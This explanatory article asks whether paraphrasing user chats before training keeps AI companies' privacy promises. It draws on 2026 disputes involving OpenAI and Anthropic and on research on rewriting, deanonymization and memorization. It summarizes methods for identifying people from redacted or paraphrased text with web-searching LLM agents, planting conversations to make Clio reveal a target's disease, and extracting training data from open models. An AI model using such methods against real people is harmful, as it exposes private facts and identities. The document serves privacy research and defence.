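# Does paraphrasing user data before training honor consent and privacy promises?

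## What do AI companies promise about user data, and where would paraphrasing come in?

The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini hold a great deal of text that their users typed, and they use part of it to train new models. Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model, billions of them in a large one, until its output comes closer to a set of examples or gets better marks from whoever grades it. Because people share medical histories and unfinished research with these systems, the companies promise that users can opt out of training, or that the company will first remove whatever identifies them. A company might also claim to keep such a promise by paraphrasing, which means that a language model rewords each conversation while keeping its meaning, and the company trains on the reworded version instead of the original. Judging that claim requires knowing what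 the company promised, and a September 2026 dispute over a mathematical proof depended on what a company had promised.

### The Codex drafts

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, took 88 hours to prove that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related equations and had relied heavily on AI models, including OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Buckmaster said that they had put all their drafts into Codex, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I.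 May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI's staff replied that the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. He has said, "I do not know whether our data was used," but he does allege, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI took on the proof after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem.

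OpenAI concedes that its effort began on September 1, after staff heard a rumor that two of the prize problems had been solved, and that it later connected the rumor with Alpöge and Buckmaster. It denies that any researcher or agent saw the pair's work before they published it, and it denies accessing any "specific user data" to solve the problem. As evidence, it says its agents proved a breakdown with no outside force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved one with a force. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that the approaches appeared to differ. But the company said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

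In that phrase, de-identified data is data with identifying details removed or masked, though what remains may still allow others to trace the person. Derived data is anything a company produces from a user's original text, such as a masked copy, a summary, a topic label or a paraphrase. So OpenAI denied looking up Buckmaster's drafts but left open a slower route, in which a processed version of them enters a training set without anyone opening the files.

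The next evening, OpenAI told the New York Times "categorically" that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex during the previous two months could have affected its model, through training or any other path. That period began in early July, so it covers the pair's breakthrough, which Willison (2026) dates to August 15 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a weblog post that borrows OpenAI's title. The denial does not cover the months before July or anything that Alpöge typed, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes no explanation of how OpenAI could be so certain. A lag between collecting chats and training on them would be enough to explain it, as would an account setting that kept Buckmaster's chats out of training. On this evidence, the key idea probably did not leak through training, and the rumor is the better documented channel.

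A biologist raised a similar worry about Anthropic in the same month. On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented a system that the company's agents had found "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Its repeated stretches of DNA resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre had used Claude throughout a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen and kept unpublished drafts and analyses of the same systems on a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Mestre does not claim that Anthropic took the work deliberately, admits to having no proof, and thinks it likelier that people steered the search more than the company disclosed. Mestre has still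 stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review report. Anthropic replied in a New York Times story, reprinted by the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer terms. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by King, Klyman and colleagues, reports that since September 2025 the company has trained on consumer chats unless the user opts out. Perhaps the reply concerned only the model that made the discovery, or only accounts with the setting off.

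### How a chat becomes training data

The path from a conversation to a model has roughly five steps, and companies document some of them much better than others.

King and colleagues at Stanford University read 28 policy documents from six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found that all six appear to train on both what users type and what the chatbot answers. Several also take in uploaded files, images or voice recordings. A chatbot often restates the user's problem before solving it, or summarizes a document the user has pasted in, so the company gets paraphrases of private text without setting out to make them. If a company promised not to train on a user's mailbox but did train on chats, it would be unclear whether the promise covered an assistant's summary of the mailbox.

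The company then cuts the link between the chat and the account. In a one-page chart of its privacy measures, OpenAI (2025) states that it separates ChatGPT conversations from user accounts before using them for model improvement, by "separating and filtering identifying information". Removing a name that the user typed in the chat, such as the signature on a letter, takes a different tool.

For the contents, OpenAI has Privacy Filter, a detector built from its own language models and a detailed list of kinds of personal information. The tool finds names, phone numbers and email addresses in large, messy datasets and masks them, leaving the surrounding text usable. OpenAI says that it can also tell an official business address from a private person's contact details, and that it beat industry leaders on benchmarks, though the chart gives no figures. OpenAI describes Privacy Filter as a step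 for training data in general, and its statement about ChatGPT conversations does not name the tool, so readers have to infer that the chats pass through it. The tool also targets personal information, and a strategy for proving a theorem contains none, so even a perfect filter would have left the mathematics in Buckmaster's drafts intact.

People read some of the chats. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published by the news site 404 Media on September 14, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. The contractors rate and criticize the chatbot's replies, partly to teach it to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they see the prompts, but the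 company acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users knew about the review. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. None of this contradicts the companies' policies. King and colleagues had already found human review in Google's and OpenAI's documents, and Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. King and colleagues also cite a Business Insider investigation in which contractors for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details, and reporters identified at least one user by name from the chats alone.

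Training is the last step, and it can use a chat in more than one way. The model may learn to imitate the text directly, or the chat may serve only as a prompt, with the model learning from a reviewer's ratings of its answers. OpenAI says this feedback comes from paid trainers, employees, outside testers and users whose settings allow it. The company then trains its models to refuse requests for private information and to repeat less of their training data. These measures limit what a model outputs but do not remove what it has learned.

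Paraphrasing would fit most naturally between masking and human review, so that contractors read, and the model trains on, only the reworded chat. Suppose a user writes, "I'm the only midwife in Kilbride, and the hospital wants me out since I reported a dosing error." Masking would replace "Kilbride" with a blank. A paraphrase might read, "A midwife who serves a small town alone fears dismissal after reporting a medication mistake." Synthetic data, meaning text that a model generates, can be much further from the source. A model could follow the original closely and invent a dialogue about a pharmacist in the same situation, or it could write a thousand workplace disputes given only the fact that some share of users ask about them. All of these count as derived data if the company started from what users wrote.

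OpenAI's chart says that the company increasingly uses its own models to generate synthetic training data for future ones, and presents this as a gain for privacy. OpenAI does not say what those models start from, which might be public text, textbook problems or only instructions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes rewording users' chats for training, and King and colleagues report no such step at any of the six developers. The published descriptions include separating data from accounts and masking, but they neither confirm nor rule out paraphrasing chats.

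### Defaults and ways out

The table shows what three of the companies do with chats by default. The OpenAI entries come mostly from its own 2026 pages. The rest rely on King and colleagues, who read the policies as they stood in May 2025 and added Anthropic's later change, so the Google row in particular may be out of date.

| | Consumer chats | Ways out | Retention | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
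| OpenAI | Training by default, for ChatGPT and Codex | Privacy portal or settings, for new conversations only; Temporary Chat | Some chats indefinitely, according to King and colleagues | No training unless the organization opts in |
| Anthropic | Training by default since September 2025; before that, only if the user opted in | An account setting | 30 days for users who opt out, five years for the rest | Separate terms; enterprise data typically excluded |
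| Google | Training by default | Temporary chats; a general opt-out is hard to find | 18 months by default; three years for chats that reviewers have read | Enterprise data typically excluded |

On Google's opt-out King and colleagues are not consistent: their text finds no clear route, while their comparison table credits the company with one.

Some of these choices have limits. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated on March 13, 2026, OpenAI tells users that once they opt out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models". It makes no such promise about conversations from before the opt-out. A fuller version of the page in the OpenAI help center adds that if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, the entire conversation may be used for training. Codex also has a separate control for "full environments", which neither the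 ChatGPT setting nor the privacy portal affects, so switching off training in ChatGPT doesn't cover all of Codex. What OpenAI was free to do with Buckmaster's and Alpöge's drafts therefore depended on the kind of account, on more than one setting, and on when those settings were last changed.

Anthropic applies consumer terms to Free, Pro and Max accounts, including Claude Code used through them, and commercial terms to products such as Claude for Work and its API. So a scientist with a personal subscription gets consumer terms even for professional work, while a colleague on a university contract may get commercial terms. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organizations get by default the privacy that consumers must ask for. They add that most people never change a default, and that OpenAI labels its opt-out switch "Improve the model for everyone", which makes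 opting out feel slightly antisocial.

More broadly, they complain that the information is scattered. They had to code six documents for OpenAI alone, and in nearly every case a side page described practices that the main privacy policy left out. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chatbot's interface. They could not tell whether using a product such as Google Docs produces training data for Gemini. Four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats.

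The passages on de-identification matter most for paraphrasing. When King and colleagues took their snapshot, only Microsoft listed what it removes from chats before training, such as names, phone numbers, addresses and account identifiers. (OpenAI's chart with Privacy Filter dates from three months later and is not part of its privacy policy.) Amazon, Google and Meta did not state whether they de-identify chats for training. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they "may" de-identify personal data and then use the result, in Anthropic's case expressly to train models. Read literally, these clauses permit de-identification without promising it, and a reworded chat with the names removed is the kind of material they describe. The wording leaves unclear whether a user's opt-out extends to such material.

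### Four promises

People on both sides of these disputes tend to treat "privacy" as one commitment when there are four, so a true statement about one can be mistaken for an answer about another.

One promise is **not to use the data**. OpenAI, for example, tells business customers that by default it does not train on their inputs or outputs. Paraphrasing is hard to reconcile with this promise, because a machine has to process the original to reword it, and the model then learns from what the original contained. A company might reply that the reworded text is no longer the customer's input, but few customers would have had that reading of "input" in mind when they signed.

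Separation from accounts and Privacy Filter are meant to keep the promise **not to identify the person**. Paraphrasing may help here, since it can drop a name that a filter missed. But a paraphrase can still identify someone without naming her, as in the midwife's case, where anyone from her town would know her from the reworded sentence.

The promise **not to reveal the content** concerns what the model later outputs and who sees it. Willison asks whether, if a secret key for an online service slips into a Codex session, a stranger who later asks for such a key could get that one. Someone at OpenAI assured Willison that the company takes great pains to prevent this, but would not describe how. A paraphrase that leaves out the key solves this problem. But for a mathematician or a company planning a product, the secret is the idea itself, which a faithful paraphrase would preserve.

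Finally, a company can promise **to respect the user's choice**. Unlike a flat promise not to use the data, this also covers users who leave training on, since they have agreed to a use for a stated purpose, as the company described it. It covers later choices too, which are harder to honor if the company has also promised not to identify users. In an article on requests to delete or correct personal data in its training material, Anthropic explains that it does not link such data to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find one person's data on request. The article deals mainly with text from public websites, but the same difficulty applies to any chat that a company has separated from the user's account. Paraphrasing would make it worse, because a search for the user's own words would no longer find the record.

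OpenAI's statements about the Navier–Stokes proof can be sorted the same way. Buckmaster had asked about the use of data. "De-identified" concerns identity, and the denial of access to "specific user data" concerns looking data up. Only the later sentence about two months of prompts directly addresses use. To test it, someone would need the account settings, a list of whatever OpenAI derived from the sessions, and the dates of the training runs, all of which OpenAI holds.

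## What does paraphrasing take out of a text, and what does it leave in?

Whether paraphrasing can keep any of the four promises depends on what survives it, and that is easiest to see in a single message. Suppose a nurse types the following into a chatbot. (The nurse, the town and the valve are fictional.)

> Hi, Dana Whitlock here, peds nurse in Harlan Falls (all 4,000 of us!!). Found out in March I have stiff person syndrome, so my arm locks when an alarm goes off, not great with an IV line in your hand. Soooo I came up with a valve: opening the pump door pinches a silicone flap shut BEFORE the line comes loose, so the drug cant free-flow into the kid. Havent shown a soul. Help me write it up? dwhitlock@example.com

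An infusion pump feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate. In free flow, the drug runs in unchecked, which can kill a child. Stiff person syndrome is a disorder that affects roughly one or two people in a million, and noise or stress can trigger muscle spasms in those who have it.

Dana might want to protect four things here. Her name and email address are direct identifiers, since either is enough to find her. Her job, the town, its size and the month of her diagnosis are indirect identifiers, which don't identify her alone but can in combination. The third thing is her writing style, such as the stretched "Soooo" and the missing apostrophes. The fourth is the substance of what she wrote, that she has this illness and that her valve closes in this way. Her diagnosis is both substance and an indirect identifier, because it is a secret that could also help identify her.

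### Four ways to rewrite it

After masking, the message would begin like this:

> Hi, NAME here, peds nurse in PLACE (all 4,000 of us!!). Found out in MONTH I have stiff person syndrome, so my arm locks when an alarm goes off...

The rest of the message stays as Dana typed it, except for the email address. A paraphrase made after masking might read:

> I am a pediatric nurse in a town of about 4,000 people, and I recently learned that I have stiff person syndrome. Alarms make my arm seize, which is dangerous while I am handling an infusion line. So I designed a valve. When someone opens the pump, the door squeezes a silicone flap closed before the line detaches, so medication cannot run into the child uncontrolled. Nobody has seen the design yet. Could you help me write a description of it?

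A summary can be more abstract:

> A health worker with a neurological condition wants help writing up a safety valve for a medical device.

And a model could write a synthetic message on the same theme:

> I'm a lab technician with arthritis and I've thought of a centrifuge lid that's easier to open. How do I describe it to a manufacturer?

| Version | Direct identifiers | Indirect identifiers | Writing style | Substance |
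|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Gone | Job, size of town and diagnosis remain | Intact | Diagnosis and design intact |
| Paraphrased | Gone | Job, size of town and diagnosis remain | Spelling and punctuation gone; order of ideas remains | Diagnosis and design intact |
| Summary | Gone | Only "health worker" and a type of illness | Gone | Type of illness; a valve exists, but not how it works |
| Synthetic | Gone | Invented ones in their place | Gone | Only the theme of an ill worker with an invention |

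The paraphrase gives away nearly as much as the masked text, though it looks much safer. If one person in a million has the syndrome, a country of 60 million has 60 such people. If one person in a thousand is a pediatric nurse, the expected number of others who are both is 0.06, so Dana is very probably the only one. The paraphrase has singled her out without naming her or her town. A reader who already knows about her illness, as many people in a town of 4,000 might, could identify her and learn about the valve. And if Dana publishes the valve next year, anyone who reads the old paraphrase can learn her diagnosis.

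This synthetic version is safe only because it strayed so far from its source. A model told to stay close might have written about a paramedic with epilepsy who invented a valve that the pump door pinches shut. That version would reveal Dana's design even though it hid her identity.

### Why a faithful paraphrase keeps the secret

A good paraphrase means the same as the original. One way to test this is to ask whether a reader could answer the same questions from either text, such as "What illness does the writer have?" or "How does the valve close?" If the paraphrase answers them, it still contains the sensitive facts. If it doesn't, it has lost part of the meaning and is closer to a summary. Better wording can't avoid this tradeoff, because the sensitive facts are part of the meaning. Only details like an email address or a password can be removed without losing meaning.

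A company could reword the harmless parts and drop the sensitive ones, but it would need a way to decide which parts are sensitive. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argued that no specification can identify them in free text, because whether a detail is private depends on context that the text may not contain. A filter will then either leave private details in or delete so much that the result is useless. That argument was directed at taggers and parsers, and today's models judge context far better, so it probably overstates the case against rewriting by a capable model. But Dana's valve is still a hard case. The only sign that it is a secret is "Havent shown a soul", which a rewriter could easily take for small talk. Without those four words, her message would look just like one about a valve already on sale.

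The valve is also the detail a company would most want to keep if it were training a model to be good at engineering. Blurring it would protect Dana but remove the main reason to train on her message.

### How much an attacker can still recover

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much private information survives different kinds of rewriting. They used patient descriptions from practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam and WildChat, a set of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They split each record into single claims, such as a symptom or a habit, and gave a simulated attacker three of them, chosen at random and reworded, much as a neighbor might know three things about someone. A search program then looked for the rewritten record that best matched those claims, and a language model scored how much of the full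 original was missing from that rewritten version.

One method was close to the paraphrase above. A model removed identifying details, and GPT-4o then reworded the result. Another was an anonymizer that Robin Staab and colleagues published in 2025. The same group had shown a year earlier that language models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from clues scattered across several posts, as Wen and Li (2026) summarize it in *AgentDoxx*. The anonymizer uses that ability to find what needs changing: a model guesses personal attributes from the text, rewrites the text to make them harder to guess, and repeats both steps. For the synthetic records, Xin and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, on the private records and had it generate new ones.

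| Treatment | Information still recoverable, medical records | Information still recoverable, chats | Accuracy on the medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 69% |
| Masking with Microsoft's Azure tool | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| Removing details, then paraphrasing | 67% | 62% | 67% |
| Staab and colleagues' anonymizer | 47% | 54% | 62% |
| Synthetic records | 48% | 17% | 61% |

The last column shows how often a model could answer the exam question from the treated patient description. With no description, it managed 44%. Untouched records score 85% rather than 100%, partly because the search sometimes picks the wrong record. Compared with no treatment, paraphrasing removed only about a fifth of what an attacker could learn from the medical records and about a quarter from the chats. The search still found the right record 70% of the time in the medical set and 74% in the chats,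 down from 92% and 97% with no treatment.

Xin and colleagues chose their title because an older kind of measure, which counts shared wording, makes the same paraphrases look well protected. It gave the paraphrased medical records a privacy score of 0.83 out of 1, where the comparison of meaning gave 0.33. (It also gave the untouched records 0.71, which doesn't inspire confidence in it.)

Paraphrasing removed some facts much better than others. When the attacker knew the first three claims in a medical record, usually age, sex and main complaint, the search found the right paraphrase 61% of the time. With the last three claims, which tended to be miscellaneous details such as lab results, it succeeded 80% of the time. Xin and colleagues suspect that models are better at removing familiar kinds of personal detail. Their version of Staab's anonymizer had a similar limit, because it worked from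 a list of eight attributes that included age, income, location and occupation but not rare diagnoses or valves.

The synthetic records protected privacy badly on the medical set and well on the chats, mostly because the two sets were generated differently. For the medical records, the researchers gave GPT-2 the exam question and its answer and asked for a patient to fit, so the new patient had to resemble the old one. For the chats, they let it generate freely. The invented chats were private, but they matched the real mix of topics less well and read less coherently. Adding differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the output, protected the records further but made the medical text less useful than no text at all.

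The medical records were exam vignettes, not records of real patients, and an attacker who knows three facts about a target is already well informed. Xin and colleagues also describe their measure as a lower bound on leakage, since a more skilled attacker might learn more.

### From a rewritten text to a name

The simulated attacker in that experiment already had a person in mind. In 2026, several groups tested whether language-model agents, which can search the web on their own, could start from a text and identify the person behind it.

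In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which its AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the 125 scientists interviewed had talked about published work. Models with web search matched 6 of the 24 to a specific publication, and some of these were theses, which have a single author. Li checked the matches by hand. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some matches relied on particular keywords and others on descriptions that shared no phrase with the paper, so rewording the transcripts would probably not have prevented them. Li also warns that the risk grows with time, because some of the scientists described work that was still under review.

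Li told Anthropic, which replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts released and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But Li notes that the interviewer had assured participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

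Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) went further in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, with a set-up closer to paraphrasing. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. A model condensed each user's posts into a profile, and the researchers removed names, handles and personal links. From these profiles, an agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people and named the wrong person in 25 cases, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. The profiles kept details such as employers and interests, and the researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their real names are easier to find than most. They also tried the agent on 33 of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews and judged that it had identified 9, though nobody can fully confirm those matches. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but the agent is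 cheap enough to use on everyone.

Wen and Li built 822 artificial interviews around public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew the right name in every case. On a test set of 143 transcripts, twelve model set-ups named the right person 75% of the time on average. Masking names and places lowered that to 62%, and paraphrasing the masked text lowered it to 46%. Several of the stronger models still named about two thirds of the people after paraphrasing.

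Those figures need some discounting because Wen and Li chose the test transcripts from those that at least one model had already solved. Their paraphrase was also very light. Masking and rewording together changed only 1.5% of the characters, and a thorough rewrite might have hidden identities better. When they ran their search on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, repeated runs settled on the same person in 43 cases, or 3.4%. So the chance that an agent will name someone from an interview is low for most people, but much higher for a pediatric nurse with a one-in-a-million illness.

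Replacing true details with plausible false ones was the most effective change to the text itself. It cut the average to 34%, and no model named the right person for 44 of the 143 transcripts. Some models flagged the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person. False details can also do harm if they lead a model to name the wrong person. Across the full set of interviews, when a model had the right name in its search results but gave a different answer, it named another specific person 82% of the time.

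### Rewriting that aims to hide more

Ordinary paraphrasing aims only to keep the meaning, so it is a weak test of what rewriting can do. Two groups have trained models with privacy as part of the goal.

Huang, MacLean and colleagues (2024) based *NAP²* on two ways people hide sensitive details when they write, which are deleting them or making them vaguer, so that "two teenage boys" becomes "some children". They collected 895 sentences from a set of casual conversations, each paired with a personal fact it revealed, and had people rewrite every sentence both ways. They then had GPT-4 produce another 3,900 examples and trained a small model on all of them. Three students judged a sample of 100 rewrites for each method.

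| Rewritten by | Leaked nothing | Kept the rest of the meaning | Read naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, obscuring | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| People, deleting | 82% | 76% | 95% |
| GPT-4, obscuring | 66% | 95% | 99% |
| Small trained model, obscuring | 53% | 93% | 98% |
| Small trained model, deleting | 72% | 91% | 95% |

A standard masking tool scored zero for leaking nothing and zero for reading naturally. People who obscured a detail kept almost everything else, which is evidence that a rewrite can be both private and useful. But every rewriter in this study knew in advance which fact to hide. Told to hide Dana's illness, a good rewriter would change "stiff person syndrome" to "a health condition" but keep the valve, because nobody had asked to hide it. The judges also looked at one sentence at a time, while an agent like those in the previous section would have the whole message and access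 to the web.

Writing style can identify a person even when the content doesn't. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) defines authorship attribution as picking the most likely author of a text from a set of candidates, and author profiling as inferring traits such as demographics from the text. In *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried to disguise style as well. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training pushes it toward those that score higher. Rewrites scored higher if they stayed close to the original in meaning, repeated none of its names and did not stand out in style.

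They tested this on restaurant and film reviews by ten authors each, training a program on the rewritten reviews and measuring how well it attributed the originals. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1, and guessing among ten authors would give about 0.1. With an ordinary paraphraser, the program still scored 0.67 on the restaurant reviews and 0.68 on the film reviews. With the new rewriter, it scored 0.51 and 0.49. Rewriting for privacy therefore helped, but scores near 0.5 are still far better than chance. Some of what remained was probably subject matter rather than style, since reviewers go back to the same kinds of restaurant and film.

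The new rewriter also kept the reviews useful for telling positive opinions from negative ones. A second program trained to do this scored 0.76 and 0.80 on the two sets, slightly above its results with the ordinary paraphraser. But a rewriter could blur almost everything in a review except its tone and still leave enough for that task. A company could protect Dana this way if it only wanted to know whether nurses like its chatbot, but not if it wanted its model to learn valve design.

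### Summaries of many people at once

Another approach is to summarize at such a high level that no single person's message shows. Anthropic's Clio, the best documented system of this kind, does this to study how people use Claude and to catch abuse, not to produce training data. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the steps. A model summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and another model removes any description that still looks private. Anthropic's analysts see only the results that pass this last check.

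Tamkin and colleagues used an automated auditor to test this on 5,000 conversations. It rated texts from 1 (identifiable to one person) to 5 (not identifiable at all). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which they counted as private. After the first summary about 1.5% did, and none of the final cluster descriptions scored below 4. A score of 3, for details that narrow someone down to a few thousand people, did not count as private, so a mention of Harlan Falls would pass, though "pediatric nurse in Harlan Falls" should not. The scale rates only how far a text narrows down a person or group, so a description of Dana's valve that said nothing about Dana would score well.

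In an independent test, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) rebuilt Clio on their own machines and ran it on 100 invented medical chats, each giving a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease. With Claude models, the first summary still included the disease in 49% of cases, even though the instructions told the model to remove identifying details. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 1.5%, because a disease without a name attached may identify nobody. But a company that trained on summaries of single conversations would often be training on the diagnosis.

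Annamalai and colleagues then attacked the later steps. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations in the data so that Clio's final descriptions would reveal the target's disease. When the copy ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, the attack worked for up to 65% of targets, and the attacker's answers were almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, it worked for 17%. The attack became harder as the number of chats grew. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, it worked for only 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. The researchers still consider this a serious breach, because all the attacker's answers in that test were correct.

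Anthropic (2026) renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each, without seeing the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published descriptions and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description kept distinctive phrases.

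The appendix also describes planting conversations as impractical, since an outsider would not know when a study was sampling or what its research question was, and would have to get past random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a study's designers, or people they know, would have that information. They are right that the audit did not test for such an attacker, but their own figures at 100,000 chats suggest that one would seldom succeed against a study of 250,000.

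For Dana, the larger protection is that Clio reports only what many users have in common, and nobody else has her valve. This would also make Clio's output poor training data, because it leaves out whatever only one person knew. The appendix treats an organization's unannounced product plans as private only when a reader could tell which organization they belong to. A system could therefore pass Anthropic's privacy test and still publish how the valve works, as long as readers couldn't tell whose design it was.

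## Does a model trained on paraphrases still learn private facts?

The paraphrase of Dana's message still mentions her diagnosis and her valve, but a company that trains on it doesn't publish it, so other people see only what the trained model writes. Whether the company keeps its promise not to reveal the content therefore depends on how much of it the model retains and whether anyone can extract it.

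Rewording user data makes a model much less likely to repeat a user's sentences. It does less to keep the model from retaining their meaning, and training on several wordings of one fact can make the model better at stating it. With or without rewording, a fact that appears once in a huge training set usually can't be retrieved from the model.

### Reciting a text and retaining its substance

Language models learn by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a short word or part of a longer one. Given "I have stiff person", a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training makes the actual next one, the start of "syndrome", more probable. If a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model can produce all of it from the first few words. This is called verbatim memorization. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* gives an example from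 the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, where a 127-page exhibit showed GPT-4 continuing the newspaper's articles from their opening sentences.

To measure recitation, researchers give a model the start of a training text and compare its continuation with the original. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used 50 tokens from a book or article and checked the next 100. Tests for substance ask about the content in new words. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of test. The researchers added invented patients to a set of medical records and gave each one an invented medicine, such as "Mabsartinib". Planted items like these are called canaries. One test gave the model a patient's record up to the medicine's name and measured the probability it assigned to that name. The other asked which medication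 starting with "M" the patient took.

Rewording weakens recitation because the model never trains on the original string. It can't reproduce "Soooo I came up with a valve" if the paraphrase says "So I designed a valve". At most it could recite the paraphrase, and if the company makes a new paraphrase for each pass through the data, no long string repeats. But a faithful paraphrase has to copy names, numbers and technical terms such as "stiff person syndrome", since they have no synonyms.

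A low rate of recitation can therefore be weak evidence of privacy. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI told a court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. That is one side's argument in a copyright case. Exact wording matters there because copyright generally protects the expression of a fact and not the fact itself, whereas Dana cares about the fact.

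Checks for exact copying miss a lot of memorized content. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact copy of the training data. They still extracted memorized content with prompts in a slightly different style, and sometimes with the original prompts, because the model produced close variants that the filter let through.

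Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, estimated how much such checks miss. They prompted OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, with only the markers that open a user's turn, and it generated questions and answers much like those it had trained on. When the researchers compared 100,000 of these with the training set character by character, almost none counted as copies. They found at least ten times as much retained data when they compared meanings with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts' meanings are similar. In one match, the model had reproduced an arithmetic problem and its solution but changed the wrong answers in the multiple-choice list. The two texts scored 0.70 for shared characters, well below the usual 0.9 cutoff, and 0.99 for meaning.

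Barbero and colleagues chose their cutoff for similarity in meaning by hand, and a model that had learned only a type of exam question might sometimes produce one close to a real question. That would not easily explain problems with identical numbers, though. The researchers also trained a model on about 930,000 extracted examples, and it did about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data but was clearly worse at following instructions.

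Researchers found that models can retain training questions even when training rewards only correct answers, which is close to using a chat only as a prompt. A model trained this way on mathematics questions reproduced some of them word for word. For some questions, the probability of the model generating them rose from about one in 100 billion before training to about one in 100,000 afterwards. The researchers couldn't explain why. All of this work used open models because the extraction method depends on controlling markers that commercial chatbots don't let users set.

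### Why several wordings can teach a fact better

The clearest evidence that rewording can help a model learn facts comes from an experiment with invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They wrote short biographies from templates and trained small models on them from scratch. They then trained each model further on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it how to answer questions, and tested it on the other half.

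| What the model read about each person | Correct answers about people in the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five rewordings, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, each in its own order | 96.6% |

The model that read one biography per person could recite the biographies almost perfectly but still failed the questions. Allen-Zhu and Li looked inside the models to find out why. Every biography gave the facts in the same order, so the model had learned to predict an employer from all the words before it, including the birth date and the university, and not from the name alone. They could read off the employer from the model's internal state just after the name only about 2% of the time, which is close to guessing. When the model had read five reworded and reordered biographies per person, they could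 do so almost always. Those versions had only the person in common, so the model had to attach each fact to the person.

Mixing the questions into the training data from the start, instead of adding them later, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with one biography per person. A company that trains on chats and documents together is closer to this setup, because chats contain many questions and answers. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy rose for the others too. A person whose details appear in a single wording may therefore be more exposed if the training data describes other people in many wordings.

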